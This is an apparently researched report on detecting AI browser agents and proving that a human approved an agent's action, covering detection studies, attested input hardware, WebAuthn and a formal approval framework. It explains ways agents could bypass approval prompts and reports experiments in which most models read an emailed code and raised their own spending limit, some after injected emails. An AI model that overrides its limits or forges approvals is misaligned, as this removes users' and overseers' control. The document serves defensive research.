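Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 records.

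The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, to tell people from agents and identify each agent. They scored it by F1, which is 1 when a classifier makes no errors. With 50 behavioural measurements, it scored 0.9994. With 418 properties of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, it scored 0.82, mainly because three of the agents could look identical on the same machine. With both kinds of data, it made no errors.

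These scores are for agents and tasks that the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser data brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but some of that recovery may be specific to the experiment, because the agents ran on a few laboratory machines or in the cloud and the classifier could partly recognise those machines. An agent in its user's own browser has the same fonts and screen size as the user, so those features would not distinguish the two.

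Choudhary and colleagues wanted to know how few measurements a detector needs. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. They compared these with over 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software, and with 5,000 simulated simple bots.

Choudhary and colleagues first trained four detectors to separate people from bots, then tested them on an AI agent's sessions. One detector classified 39.1% of the sessions as human, two others classified 34.5% and 30.0% as human, and the fourth classified none as human. After the researchers retrained detectors with "agent" as a third category, none missed an agent session in 30 runs. They attribute the earlier failures to the missing category, but concede that a detector with only two categories would also catch agents if its training data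 labelled them as bots. A detector therefore mainly needs examples of agents in its training data.

The team then tried all 9,401 combinations of up to five measurements out of 17. Two were enough to catch every agent session, for example the rate of pointer movements and the share of clicks that came just after a sudden jump of the pointer. A second search, which removed measurements one at a time, left the rate of pointer movements and the variation in press duration. With that pair, the detector labelled no person or bot as an agent. With one other measurement used alone, the detector labelled every visitor an agent, and so caught every agent session too.

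Choudhary and colleagues trace these signals to Playwright, which doesn't produce the stream of movement and wheel events that a physical mouse does. They left out input sent through the operating system or a hardware device, and they expect agents using it would probably escape their detector. The perfect score therefore applies to one model and one automation tool. The human data are also a poor match because they come from people solving CAPTCHAs, which consists largely of moving the mouse. The team got the same result after removing typing and scrolling measurements, but they kept the rate of pointer movements, which would presumably be much lower for someone reading a long article.

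### What deployed services appear to score

Wang and colleagues also put their website behind the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only the seventh, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The researchers' own classifier detected all seven, but they had trained it on hundreds of labelled visits by each agent, and they didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

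*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) examined what two common services, Cloudflare's Turnstile and Google's reCAPTCHA, check when they judge a visitor without showing a puzzle. The researchers ran four open-source agents on their own login pages, changed the browser's set-up step by step, and made 20 attempts with each combination.

Turnstile appeared to score how the agent generated its input and whether the browser was a genuine copy of Chrome, though the relative weight of the two differed between agents. Having a Google account made no difference to Turnstile. The third version of reCAPTCHA, which gives each session a score, depended mainly on whether the browser had an established Google account, and hardly at all on how the agent typed or clicked. In a survey of 350,174 home pages, Ousat and colleagues found this version of reCAPTCHA on two-thirds of the sites that used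 any of four such services.

An established account is evidence that a session belongs to a real customer, but only weak evidence that the customer is the one clicking, because an agent in her browser uses the same account.

Cloudflare now also sells a product that watches the whole visit, Precursor, which launched on 13 July (Cloudflare, *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare adds a script to a site's pages to record pointer movement, keyboard activity, changes of the selected field and whether the page is visible. Cloudflare's servers compare these signals with one another and adjust the visitor's score. The record builds up over the session, so reloading the page doesn't clear it.

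Elmore and Wolters argue that software can look human briefly, but that this is hard to keep up. A person's hand moves in arcs around the wrist and trembles slightly, and people need time to react to what they see. They say that Precursor records the timing of keys but not which keys the visitor pressed, and that Cloudflare doesn't tie the data to accounts or lasting profiles. They also promise fewer interruptions for real users. The announcement is a vendor's account of its own product and includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

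### Why most alarms could be false

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector combining behaviour with checks on the browser wrongly flagged 2.58% of human sessions (its false-positive rate).

Suppose a website receives 10,000 human sessions and 10 scripted ones, and the detector catches all 10. It also flags 10,000 × 0.0258 = 258 people. Of the 268 alarms, 10 are right, which is 3.7%. The result depends heavily on how common scripted sessions are:

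| Human sessions | Scripted sessions, all caught | People flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 258 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 258 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 258 | 79% |

Wang and colleagues had about 13 agent records for every human one, so their scores don't show how often a visitor flagged as an agent would actually be one on a site where nearly all visitors are people.

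The 2.58% rate is uncertain. Nilforushan and colleagues measured it on 155 human sessions from the FP-Agent data, of which the detector flagged four. If those sessions were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, but they weren't independent, because each student contributed several. The team apparently also used the same sessions to set the detector's thresholds, which tends to make a rate look better than it is. In another of their tests, the rate ranged from 3.2% to 7.9%.

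The example is also generous about detection. Nilforushan and colleagues found that passive checks missed agents built to avoid them.

### One approval instead of a whole visit

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or one minute if it also had the browser data. A website can wait that long, but a monitor deciding whether to release the bank statements may have only one click to judge by.

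| Signal | Over a whole visit | One mouse click on Allow | One key press on Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer path | Many movements | The approach to the button | None |
| Press duration | Average and variation | One value | One value |
| Typing rhythm | Many intervals | None | None |
| Scrolling | Many movements | Usually none | Usually none |
| Pauses | A pattern | The time since the prompt appeared | The time since the prompt appeared |

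Variation in press duration, one of the two measurements in Choudhary and colleagues' second pair, can't be calculated from a single click. The pointer's movement toward its target is still useful, but a tap on a touch screen has no such movement. An approval that reaches the editor's Agent Host as a message normally carries none of these signals.

The monitor could look back over the session, but the user and the agent both acted in it. The user typed the request, the agent clicked through several pages, and then one of them pressed Allow. The three studies gave each session a single label. The label "agent" would be correct for this session, but it would not show whether the user or the agent pressed Allow.

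Unlike a website, the monitor can identify which agent is installed, so it needs to recognise only that agent's way of clicking, and it can compare the press with the clicks in the agent's own log. Its mistakes can also do less harm, because it can ask the user to confirm again where a website might lock a customer out. If the user answers 50 prompts a day and the 2.58% rate held for single clicks, which is optimistic, she would see one or two extra questions a day. Each extra question would have to reach her by a route that the agent can't operate, or the agent could answer it too.

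Behaviour can therefore justify asking a second question, but it is weak grounds for approval, so a natural-looking click shouldn't be enough to release the file.

### People whose input looks scripted

Many signs of an agent are also signs of assistive technology. A screen reader can press a button without pointer movement. Dictation software may enter a whole sentence at once, much as an agent does when it pastes text. Password managers also fill in fields without key presses.

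Elmore and Wolters unintentionally give another example when they write that Precursor checks whether keyboard events occur only while a text field is selected. Someone who can't use a mouse may move through the entire page with the Tab key, outside any text field. Cloudflare may make allowances for this, but the announcement doesn't describe any.

None of the studies described here measured how often detectors flag people who use such tools. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their students don't represent the full range of human behaviour, and Nilforushan and colleagues say their false-positive rate doesn't cover assistive tools.

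An average false-positive rate can hide a detector's failure on a small group. If 100 of the 10,000 human sessions come from people who use a screen reader and the detector flags all of them, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point, but the site becomes unusable for that group. A monitor that refused approvals that arrive without pointer movement would also block these people, and anyone who prefers the keyboard.

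### Agents that declare themselves

Agents can also identify themselves, so that a website doesn't have to infer from behaviour whether it is dealing with one. Under Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent's operator signs part of each request to a website with a cryptographic key. The site can check the signature to learn which operator sent the request. The signature is much harder to fake than the line of text that traditionally identifies a browser.

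Signing is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern among the agents that didn't take part at the time of their study, and agents that do take part can choose which requests to sign. Even an honest agent may have reason not to sign. In the Cloudflare test, the only agent that the service fully blocked was probably the one that had identified itself. Websites that want agents to sign will have to offer something in return, such as access that unsigned agents don't get.

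A signature doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes BotBase, a directory of known bots and agents in which the company can withdraw verified status from those that abuse its trust.

A signed request identifies the operator but not the origin of each click, which is too coarse for a monitor. It would be more useful for the browser to label each of the agent's clicks, because the monitor could then refuse those clicks without studying pointer paths. The monitor would still accept approval from a user who dictates it, since her click wouldn't carry the label.

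A missing label would prove very little, because only software that cooperates would add one. A rogue extension or another program on the computer wouldn't, and neither would an agent whose developers wanted it to pass as a person.

The browser can label an agent's clicks even when the model has been manipulated. If planted text leads the agent to approve its own upload, the browser still creates the click and labels it as the agent's, and the model can't prevent this. The protection fails if the agent has another tool that can click without the label, such as a terminal from which it can inject input through the operating system.

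## Attested keyboards and protected input paths

An attacker who controls the browser or the operating system can remove the browser's label on an agent's clicks or write a false one. Attestation lets another party check a signed statement about the input without trusting the software that relayed it.

In the bank statement case, a small protected component would sign a record that a key or mouse button was pressed just before the approval. The browser, editor and operating system would pass the record to the monitor but couldn't alter it without invalidating the signature.

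*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that a signature identifies the key that signed a record, but not the condition of the machine that held the key. The component therefore also has to prove that it is running the right code. The receiver has to check that this evidence is new, usually by looking for a nonce, a number that should appear only once. Sokolov found that two reference schemes in Veraison, an open-source attestation checker, omitted this check, and showed that one accepted old evidence as current. His evidence described an agent's actions, not a person's typing, but the same mistake in an approval system would let an attacker reuse the user's signed approval from last week.

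### How Not-a-Bot signs a request

In *Not-a-Bot*, Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009) wanted servers to favour human-generated requests over spam, fake advertising clicks and floods of traffic from hijacked computers. They assumed that the attacker controlled the operating system and every application on the user's machine.

The protected component, called the attester, runs underneath the operating system and reads input directly from the keyboard and mouse ports. Clicks that a program creates with SendInput or uinput never pass through those ports, so they don't count as user input. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the computer's main board, protects the attester's signing key. At start-up, the TPM records a fingerprint of the attester and of the software that starts before it. It releases the key only if both match the fingerprints taken at installation, so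 malware that replaced the attester couldn't use the key to sign anything.

When the user sends an email, her email program computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the whole message, and passes it to the attester. If the last key press or click was recent enough, the attester returns an attestation with six parts, ⟨*d*, *n*, *δ*ₘ, *δ*ₖ, *σ*, *C*⟩:

- *d* is the digest of the message
- *n* is a nonce
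- *δ*ₘ and *δ*ₖ are the times since the last mouse and keyboard activity
- *σ* is the attester's signature over the first four parts
- *C* is a certificate showing that a genuine TPM vouches for the attester and its key

The email program attaches this to the message. The receiving server then makes four checks:

1. The certificate leads back to a genuine TPM and an approved attester.
2. The digest matches the message that arrived.
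3. The times are below the server's limit.
4. Nobody has used the nonce before.

For web clicks, the attester requires input within the last second and omits the two times so that websites can't track a person's activity too closely. It also signs anonymously, so the signature shows the server that a genuine attester detected input, but not which computer it was on. Anonymity suits email, but a monitor guarding one user's files would need to verify that the input came from her keyboard and not an attacker's.

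### What the traces showed

Gummadi and colleagues tested the idea by simulation, using a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 people at Intel, to which they added recorded spam and other attack traffic. They assumed the malicious program would wait for the user to type or click before requesting attestations.

Even so, spam that got past a filter fell by more than 92%. The mail server used a much stricter filter than usual, and attestations let through the genuine messages that it would otherwise have rejected. In the other two tests, the servers gave low priority to at least 89% of the flood traffic and refused at least 87% of the fake advertising clicks. The servers did not penalize any request from a person in any test.

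The overhead was low. The attester had fewer than 500 lines of code, on top of about 30,000 in the rest of the trusted software, and took at most 10 milliseconds to sign a request on a processor of the time.

### One click can justify any request

Like the operating-system monitors, the attester relies on timing and receives no information about what the user clicked. If she clicks "Next page" and, half a second later, a malicious program submits the digest of a request to upload her bank statements, the attester signs it and all four of the receiver's checks pass. The digest proves that nobody changed the request after the attester signed it, but not that the user saw it.

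Gummadi and colleagues call this harvesting and limit it by allowing at most one attestation a second. If the user clicks 12 times a minute, a malicious program could collect up to 720 attestations in an hour. That seriously restricts a spammer, who may want to send tens of thousands of messages in a few hours, but it doesn't stop someone who needs only one upload.

They considered two designs that would have come closer to capturing the user's intention. In one, the attester would compare recent keystrokes with the content of the request and raise an alarm if, say, less than 60% matched. This would be complicated because people often switch windows and rewrite their sentences, and it wouldn't work for an agent's request, which the user hasn't typed.

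In the other design, the attester would briefly take over the keyboard, mouse and screen and display a question about the particular email. Only the user could answer, since the operating system would have no access to those devices. They rejected this because people would find it annoying and soon click OK every time. That was a good reason in 2009, when they wanted to cover every email and web click. It is a weaker reason for an agent in an editor that already approves routine actions automatically, because the question might appear only a few times a day.

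Not-a-Bot has an early version of saved approvals. A script that sends email at night runs without user input, so the user can press Ctrl-Alt-F4 and a number to grant it that many attestations in advance. The attester keeps them until the script has a message ready. However, another program can steal the attestations by posing as the script, and the user approves a number of messages without seeing any of them.

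### SGXIO and the protected driver

A different approach is a trusted path, which lets the user's keyboard or screen exchange data with one program without other software being able to read or alter it. *SGXIO* (Weiser and Werner, 2017) presents a design based on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX lets a program keep part of its code and data in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor closes to all other software, including the operating system. The processor can also sign a statement of which code an enclave is running. But SGX has no general way to protect data passing between the keyboard and the enclave.

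SGXIO uses a hypervisor, a small program underneath the operating system that controls access to the hardware. The hypervisor reserves the keyboard for a protected driver. Most of the time, the driver passes key presses to the operating system unencrypted. When a protected application requests the trusted path, the driver encrypts the key presses first, so the operating system relays data that it can't read.

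The driver and the application need a shared key. The application's enclave picks a random number and has the processor compute a code from that number and the identities of both enclaves. This code becomes the 128-bit key. The application's enclave sends the driver only the random number and its own identity. The driver's enclave can then recompute the code, but other software can't.

An attacker could run an exact copy of the driver in a fake environment and feed it invented key presses. If only the driver's code were checked, the copy would pass as genuine and the attacker could impersonate the user. SGXIO prevents this by linking approval of the driver to how the computer started. A special enclave checks the TPM's start-up record, and the hypervisor hides both that enclave and the TPM from the operating system, so a copy running there can't get approved.

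A bank could use the chain of attestations to check the path to the customer's keyboard. The customer can't check a signature in her head, so the application shows her a prearranged secret, like the picture in Overhaul's alerts. Weiser and Werner present a design and analyze its security, but they don't measure its speed or study how people would use it.

### Fidelius and the two added devices

*Fidelius* (Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues, 2018) is a working prototype for web forms. It also uses an SGX enclave but replaces the hypervisor with two Raspberry Pi computers, one between the keyboard and the PC and one between the PC and the screen.

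When the user selects a protected field, such as a card number, the keyboard device starts to encrypt what she types. It sends messages at a constant rate, most of them empty, because the rhythm of typing can reveal which keys she pressed. Each message includes a counter and the website's address, so an attacker can't replay it later or use it on another site. The enclave decrypts the text and sends an encrypted picture of the field to the screen device, which lays it over the normal display. Malware that takes a screenshot captures the page without the card number, because the screen device adds the number after the page image has left the computer.

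A light on each device shows that protection is on. The screen device also reserves a strip at the bottom of the display for the website's address and the name of the selected field. The strip is needed because malware still controls the rest of the page and could swap the labels "username" and "password". Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledge that people often ignore such indicators.

The devices and the enclave need shared keys too. The researchers suggest exchanging them when the computer is new and presumably clean, or having the devices and the enclave attest to each other. In the prototype, they set up the keys by hand.

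On a login form, the delay from a key press to the updated display was 201.8 milliseconds, not counting transfer time between the devices and the PC. Nearly all of it came from the display side, since the keyboard path took only 10.59 milliseconds. This delay is slow for typing but would hardly matter for answering an approval prompt. Protected fields added 35.3 milliseconds to page loading, not counting remote attestation. The enclave contained 8,450 lines of code, compared with nearly 19 million in Chrome.

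Fidelius protects the keyboard but not the mouse. When the user clicks the submit button, the ordinary browser reports the click to the enclave, and a hijacked browser could presumably report a click that never happened. Fidelius would therefore add very little protection to a form with Allow and Deny buttons. A safer form would make the user type a word such as SEND into a protected field. The field's name, shown in the reserved strip, would describe the upload. The browser could still submit the form early, but the word would be missing.

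### The four questions again

| | Not-a-Bot | SGXIO | Fidelius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the browser generate the event, or did script make it? | Not checked; a script's request can follow a real click | The path bypasses the browser | Script can't forge protected typing, but the browser reports the submit click |
| Did a physical device produce it? | A device produced some input recently, perhaps for another purpose | Yes, if the hypervisor and driver pass their checks | Yes for protected typing, no for the mouse |
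| Did a person move the device? | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Did that person mean to permit this action? | Guessed from timing | Only if the application shows the action and she reads it | Only if the field's name describes the action and she reads it |

These designs can show that input came from a physical device much more reliably than an ordinary computer can, but none of them tests whether a person pressed the keys. If somebody plugs a gadget that types by itself into Fidelius's keyboard device, Fidelius will encrypt the gadget's output just as it would the user's. Gummadi and colleagues assume that users don't build such hardware, and Weiser and Werner exclude physical attackers because anyone at the keyboard can impersonate the user anyway. These assumptions are reasonable for malware on a distant server and for agents, which usually can't press physical keys. They are less reasonable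 if the user wants to avoid the prompts, as buyers of auto-accept extensions do, since a cheap gadget could press the key for her.

### What happened to the hardware

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for giving agents keys that malware can't copy, still lists Linux with a TPM as one of its first targets. But a TPM only guards keys and start-up records and has no connection to the keyboard, so a computer maker would also have to supply something like Not-a-Bot's attester.

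SGX has largely gone from personal computers. Intel included it in the sixth to tenth generations of its Core processors and dropped it from the eleventh. As of September 2024, Intel still explained on its support pages that newer processors can't play 4K Blu-ray discs because the discs' copy protection needs SGX.

On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the online service that checked attestations from SGX enclaves on older PCs and workstations, explaining that many of the products that used the service were past the end of their support. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* now lists one remaining attestation method, which it recommends to businesses, data centres and cloud providers. SGX therefore remains in use mainly in servers, where there is usually no user at the keyboard.

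In 2018, Eskandarian and colleagues wrote that SGX had become too weak for Fidelius because recent attacks could infer an enclave's secrets from side effects such as timing. They expected Intel to fix SGX and suggested a separate security processor as an alternative. The idea behind Fidelius doesn't depend on Intel, but anyone who wanted to use it on a new laptop would have to port it to different hardware.

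### Why an agent's prompt falls outside the path

Even if a manufacturer sold a laptop with a protected keyboard, the keyboard alone would not protect a user's answer to an agent's approval prompt. SGXIO's protected path ends at an enclave and Fidelius's at a form field, but ordinary application code, such as the VS Code window, draws the prompt and passes on the answer. An attacker who controls that code could change a "no" to a "yes", even if the keystroke itself was protected.

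The editor's developers could move the whole decision into an enclave, which would display the proposed upload, read the user's answer and sign it. The program that releases the file would then have to refuse any upload without a valid signature. In Not-a-Bot, the recipient of a request can do this check, because the mail server's operator or the advertising company wants to know whether a person caused the request. But the recipient of the bank statements may be the attacker, who would accept them without attestation. A monitor between the agent and the network would therefore have to check the signature, and run where the agent can't reconfigure it.

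An agent that works from screenshots couldn't read or type into a field protected by Fidelius, so it couldn't approve its own upload. It also couldn't fill in a protected payment form when the user wanted it to. A screen reader or dictation program running on the ordinary operating system would presumably have the same trouble. Gummadi and colleagues thought their attester could one day cover microphones, which would help people who dictate, but a recording played near the microphone might then pass for a person speaking.

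One advantage of signed input is that VS Code's Agent Host could check an attestation sent with an approval from another computer, whatever network or software carried it. Microsoft would first have to add a field for the attestation to the approval message. Not-a-Bot dealt with a similar case, in which an email program on a remote machine gets its attestation from the computer in front of the user.

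### Newer proposals

Recent work on agents mostly attests keys, records or separate devices instead of the computer's own keyboard. *Agent Authenticator* includes human approval for certain actions, but nobody has built the full system yet. According to the paper, most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature. This would also be a problem for an attested keyboard, because a chip could sign an approval correctly without any proof of whether the editor or a malicious program had requested it.

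*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes the same difficulty with agents that sign documents and code. A hardware keystore stops malware from copying the key, but once a signing session is open, the hardware cannot distinguish the operator's requests from those an attacker planted in something the agent read. Sambrook and Sovio put five layers of checks in front of the keystore. In a 144-case test, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 18.1% to zero, which suggests that the protection came from filtering requests before they reached the hardware.

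Others move the approval to a phone, as Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) do in *I-HITL*. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compared approval on a phone with a trusted confirmation on the same computer and found that the phone added nothing measurable in their experiments. If that holds more widely, a protected prompt on the laptop would be enough. The main argument for the phone would then be that the user already owns one, while few laptops have a protected path from the keyboard.

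## Security keys and separate approval devices

A security key is a small device that signs a login when its owner touches it. It signs internally, so a program on the computer can't copy its secret, and an agent normally can't touch it. Websites request these signatures through a browser standard called WebAuthn. A phone or laptop can also sign after a fingerprint or face scan, using a stored credential called a passkey. A service could require the same kind of signature before it carries out an agent's riskier requests.

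### What the device signs

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the latest draft of the standard, calls the signing device an authenticator. When a user registers an authenticator with a website, the device creates a pair of keys for that site, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. To request a signature later, the site's server sends a challenge, a string of random bytes (32 in W3C's example).

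The browser puts the challenge in a short record, the client data *C*, together with the site's origin and the type of request. It sends the authenticator only a hash of this record, which is a fixed-length fingerprint. The authenticator adds 37 bytes of its own, *A*: a 32-byte hash of the site's name, one byte of flags and a four-byte counter. The signature is

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *A* ‖ SHA-256(*C*))

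where *k* is the private key, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and SHA-256 is the hash function. If anyone changes *A* or *C* afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

Two of the flags concern the user. The user presence flag means somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. The user verification flag means the authenticator also checked a PIN, password or biometric such as a fingerprint. The server receives only the result of that check.

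An authenticator's counter rises with each signature. If a new value is no higher than the last one the server stored, two copies of the private key may be in use. W3C treats this as a warning, not proof, because a faulty device or messages that arrive out of order can have the same effect. Some authenticators always send zero.

### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the user keeps her bank statements with an online storage service, and the agent asks the service to send them to an outside address. The service requires a security key for this request.

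1. The server creates a random challenge and stores it with the file name and the address.
2. The service's page describes the request to the user and passes the challenge to her browser.
3. The browser builds the client data and sends its hash to the key.
4. The user touches the key.
5. The key sets the presence flag to 1, raises its counter and signs.
6. The server checks the challenge, the origin, the site's hash, the presence flag, the signature and the counter.
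7. The server looks up the request it stored with that challenge and sends the file.

The challenge is a nonce, so an attacker can't reuse an old signature. If the service needs evidence of who touched the key, it can also require user verification, although several people may know the same PIN or have fingerprints enrolled on the same device.

### What a touch proves

If the key is genuine hardware, a valid signature shows that a person was probably at the device while the request was open. This is much stronger evidence than a press of the Allow button, since neither page script nor injected input can physically touch the key.

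The signature doesn't show which request the user meant to approve. A key without a display receives a hash and can't show her what it represents, so she has to rely on the computer's screen. An attacker who controls the page can display "Sign in to continue" while the challenge is for an upload. The user's touch is real, so the server's checks all pass. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the key can detect only the touch.

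The origin check protects the user from a fake website as long as the browser reports the origin correctly. A hijacked browser could write a false origin into the client data. Breckenridge and colleagues note that formal security analyses of FIDO2, the family of standards that includes WebAuthn, exclude compromised browsers from their guarantees.

### Software authenticators and synced passkeys

An authenticator can also be ordinary software on the user's computer, in which case the presence flag is only as reliable as that software. For testing, W3C defines virtual authenticators, which a program can add to a browser through WebDriver. One setting determines the result of every presence test, which succeeds by default, and another determines the result of user verification.

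A virtual authenticator can't sign for a security key that the user has already registered, because it doesn't have the private key. But an agent working in the user's logged-in session might register a software authenticator on the account and then use it to approve its own requests. A service can prevent this by requiring a signature from an existing key before it accepts a new one. It should also check the presence flag at registration, since the standard lets a browser create a passkey without a touch if it has already collected the user's consent.

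Synced passkeys are also weaker evidence that the user was physically present. The user's devices hold copies of the same private key, so a signature doesn't show which device made it. One copy may be on the laptop where the agent runs. If that laptop accepts a typed PIN in place of a fingerprint, a program that has captured the PIN might be able to enter it.

The server can tell whether a passkey can be backed up to other devices from a flag that is fixed when the authenticator creates it. A second flag shows whether the passkey is currently backed up. A service that needs a touch on one particular device can refuse any passkey that allows backup.

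The authenticator sets all these flags, so the service needs a reason to trust them, which attestation can provide. At registration, the authenticator signs the new public key with another key that its manufacturer vouches for. The service can then check the make and model, and accept only models known to require a physical touch. Without attestation, an authenticator can identify itself as any model, and according to W3C it provides "no guarantees about its operation". Even with attestation, a security key without a screen can't show the user what she is approving.

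### What agent products ask for

The agent products that Breckenridge and colleagues describe mostly use weaker checks than a security key. Duo, in the last row of the table, is a general login product that any service can use for approval requests.

| Product | What it asks for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK | A yes from software on the agent's computer | An agent with access to the command line could start a program that supplies the yes |
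| Circle's agent wallet | A code emailed to the owner, before a change to the spending limit | The agent may be able to read the owner's email |
| World's human-in-the-loop package | Confirmation in World's phone app | The app shows a summary that the agent wrote, and the package doesn't check that the reply is for the same action |
| Duo's push approval | A tap on the phone, or a biometric check if the service requires one | The service receives an answer but no proof of which device gave it |

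The researchers tested Circle's emailed codes with ten models. Each model controlled a wallet holding USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, and could browse the web and read the user's email. The wallet had a daily limit of 0.01 USDC, and the inbox contained three invoices for that amount. The researchers didn't mention the limit in the agent's instructions, but they told the agent to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints.

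Nine of the ten models read the code from the inbox and raised their own limit in at least one of 20 runs, although no attacker was involved. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the daily limit to 5 USDC to pay invoices worth 0.03 USDC, and mentioned this in its final report. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never raised the limit; it paid what it could and told the user about the rest. The agents were also told that they were working without human supervision, which may have made them less likely to stop and ask.

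In another experiment, the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, and an attacker impersonated the user in emails sent to it. Five of the ten models raised the limit and paid the attacker in at least one run. Most of the successful attacks were on Qwen and DeepSeek models, while attacks on the GPT and Claude models mostly failed.

Breckenridge and colleagues reported the results to Circle on 22 September 2026, and Circle now warns users not to give an agent unrestricted access to the inbox that receives the codes. The warning is sensible but may be hard to follow, because people use personal agents partly to deal with their email.

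### When an approval can be safe

The same researchers cite these failures as the reason for their formal definition of safe approval, which they call inalienable human-in-the-loop, or I-HITL. The definition starts with three parties: the person, the platform and the service. The platform is the computer the person uses, and the service carries out the action. The definition assumes the agent controls the platform completely and the service is honest.

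An I-HITL protocol must be complete, meaning that the service accepts an approval the person really gave, and approval-binding, meaning that nobody can make the service accept an approval she didn't give. Whether a protocol can have both properties depends on the channels between the parties. Breckenridge and colleagues label these channels by what an attacker can do to the messages.

| Channel | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker insert messages? |
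|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The attacker can also block or delay messages on any channel.

They first prove that no protocol between these three parties alone can have both properties. The agent can run a program that imitates the person, let that program answer yes, and pass the answer on. The service receives the same messages it would from a real approval, so it cannot tell the difference. The proof assumes that the person and the service share no secret at the start. A password would hardly help, since the person would have to type it into the computer that the agent controls.

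The researchers therefore add a trusted entity outside the agent's control, which is usually a device but could be a bank branch. They prove that a safe protocol exists if and only if the trusted device meets a condition on each side:

- **The person's side:** the device can show her something that the agent can't read, or receive something from her that the agent can't forge.
- **The service's side:** the device can receive something from the service that the agent can't read, or send it something that the agent can't forge.

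A device with a private display uses a code to meet the condition on the person's side. The device shows "Send bank-statements.pdf to this address?" with a new code, and the user types the code into her laptop if she agrees. The agent can read the code once she has typed it, but the code works only for that request.

Software can't forge the press of a physical button. But a press sends only one bit, so it can't show what the user agreed to unless she can trust the display. A trusted keypad is different because she can type the details of the request herself. The next table shows which combinations of input and display meet the condition on the user's side.

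| What the agent can do to the display | No trusted input | Trusted button | Trusted keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake it and read it | No | No | Yes |
| Fake it but not read it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read it but not fake it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary security key has a trusted button but relies on the laptop's screen, which the agent can fake and read. The key therefore fails as an approval device, no matter how good its attestation is.

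### A user who wants the agent to approve

Most security designs assume that the user is on the defender's side. Breckenridge and colleagues also consider a user who wants the agent to approve its own requests. She may be tired of the prompts or want to blame the agent if something goes wrong. The demand for extensions that press Allow automatically suggests that such users exist.

Such a user may try to copy the key out of her device and give it to the agent. How the device manages its keys determines whether she can. Many cryptocurrency wallets derive their keys from a recovery phrase that the user writes down, so she could enter the phrase into software that the agent controls. The service would then receive valid signatures from the agent and couldn't tell them from hers.

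A key that never leaves the hardware prevents this, but the service has to verify that the key is of this kind and can't rely on the user's claim. It can do so through attestation, in which the manufacturer's signature can show that the device created the key and that the user can't extract it.

| Key in the device | Safe if the user is honest? | Safe if she wants to delegate? |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | No | No |
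| Attested, but the user can extract it | Yes | No |
| Attested, and nobody can extract it | Yes | Yes |

The researchers call a protocol weak if it works only with an honest user, and strong if it also works against a user who wants to delegate approval. A strong protocol gives an employer or a regulator evidence that a person approved the action. That person can still approve everything without reading it, but can't credibly claim afterwards that the agent forged the approval.

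The definition excludes gadgets that press the button for the user, because building one takes effort and makes it hard to deny responsibility. The user could also lend the approval device to a colleague, and only a biometric check at every approval would stop that.

### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues found few existing devices that could support a strong protocol. One is the Wultra Talisman, a USB token with its own screen and keypad, which banks and companies issue to their customers. It uses WebAuthn, but the service encodes the action in the challenge, and the token displays the action before the user enters her PIN. Ledger's hardware wallets could also qualify, but someone would have to write a suitable app.

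Authenticator apps that show six-digit codes fail in two ways. A code works for any request during the short time it is valid, and the secret used to generate the codes usually reaches the phone through a QR code on the computer's screen, where the agent could read it. Duo's app has a similar weakness at enrolment, because an agent that reads the activation code on the computer could register its own key.

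For people who don't want to carry another device, the researchers built Countersign, a prototype app for Android phones and iPhones. It displays the request, asks for a biometric check, and signs the exact text on the screen. A tap wouldn't be enough because agents that operate phones can also tap. The biometric sensor sends its reading to secure hardware, and other software on the phone can't imitate that reading.

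On Android, Countersign uses secure hardware that requires a biometric check for each signature, and the key's attestation confirms this. On an iPhone, the service has to rely on the app to report the check, and it can't tell whether the phone is jailbroken. Both versions depend on the operating system to display the request accurately. Android's Protected Confirmation feature once drew the prompt in protected hardware instead, but Google dropped it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

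The service also has to support the protocol. For a file on the user's own laptop, this means running a separate local service that the agent can't reach, much like the monitor that a protected keyboard would need.

### Lost devices and accessibility

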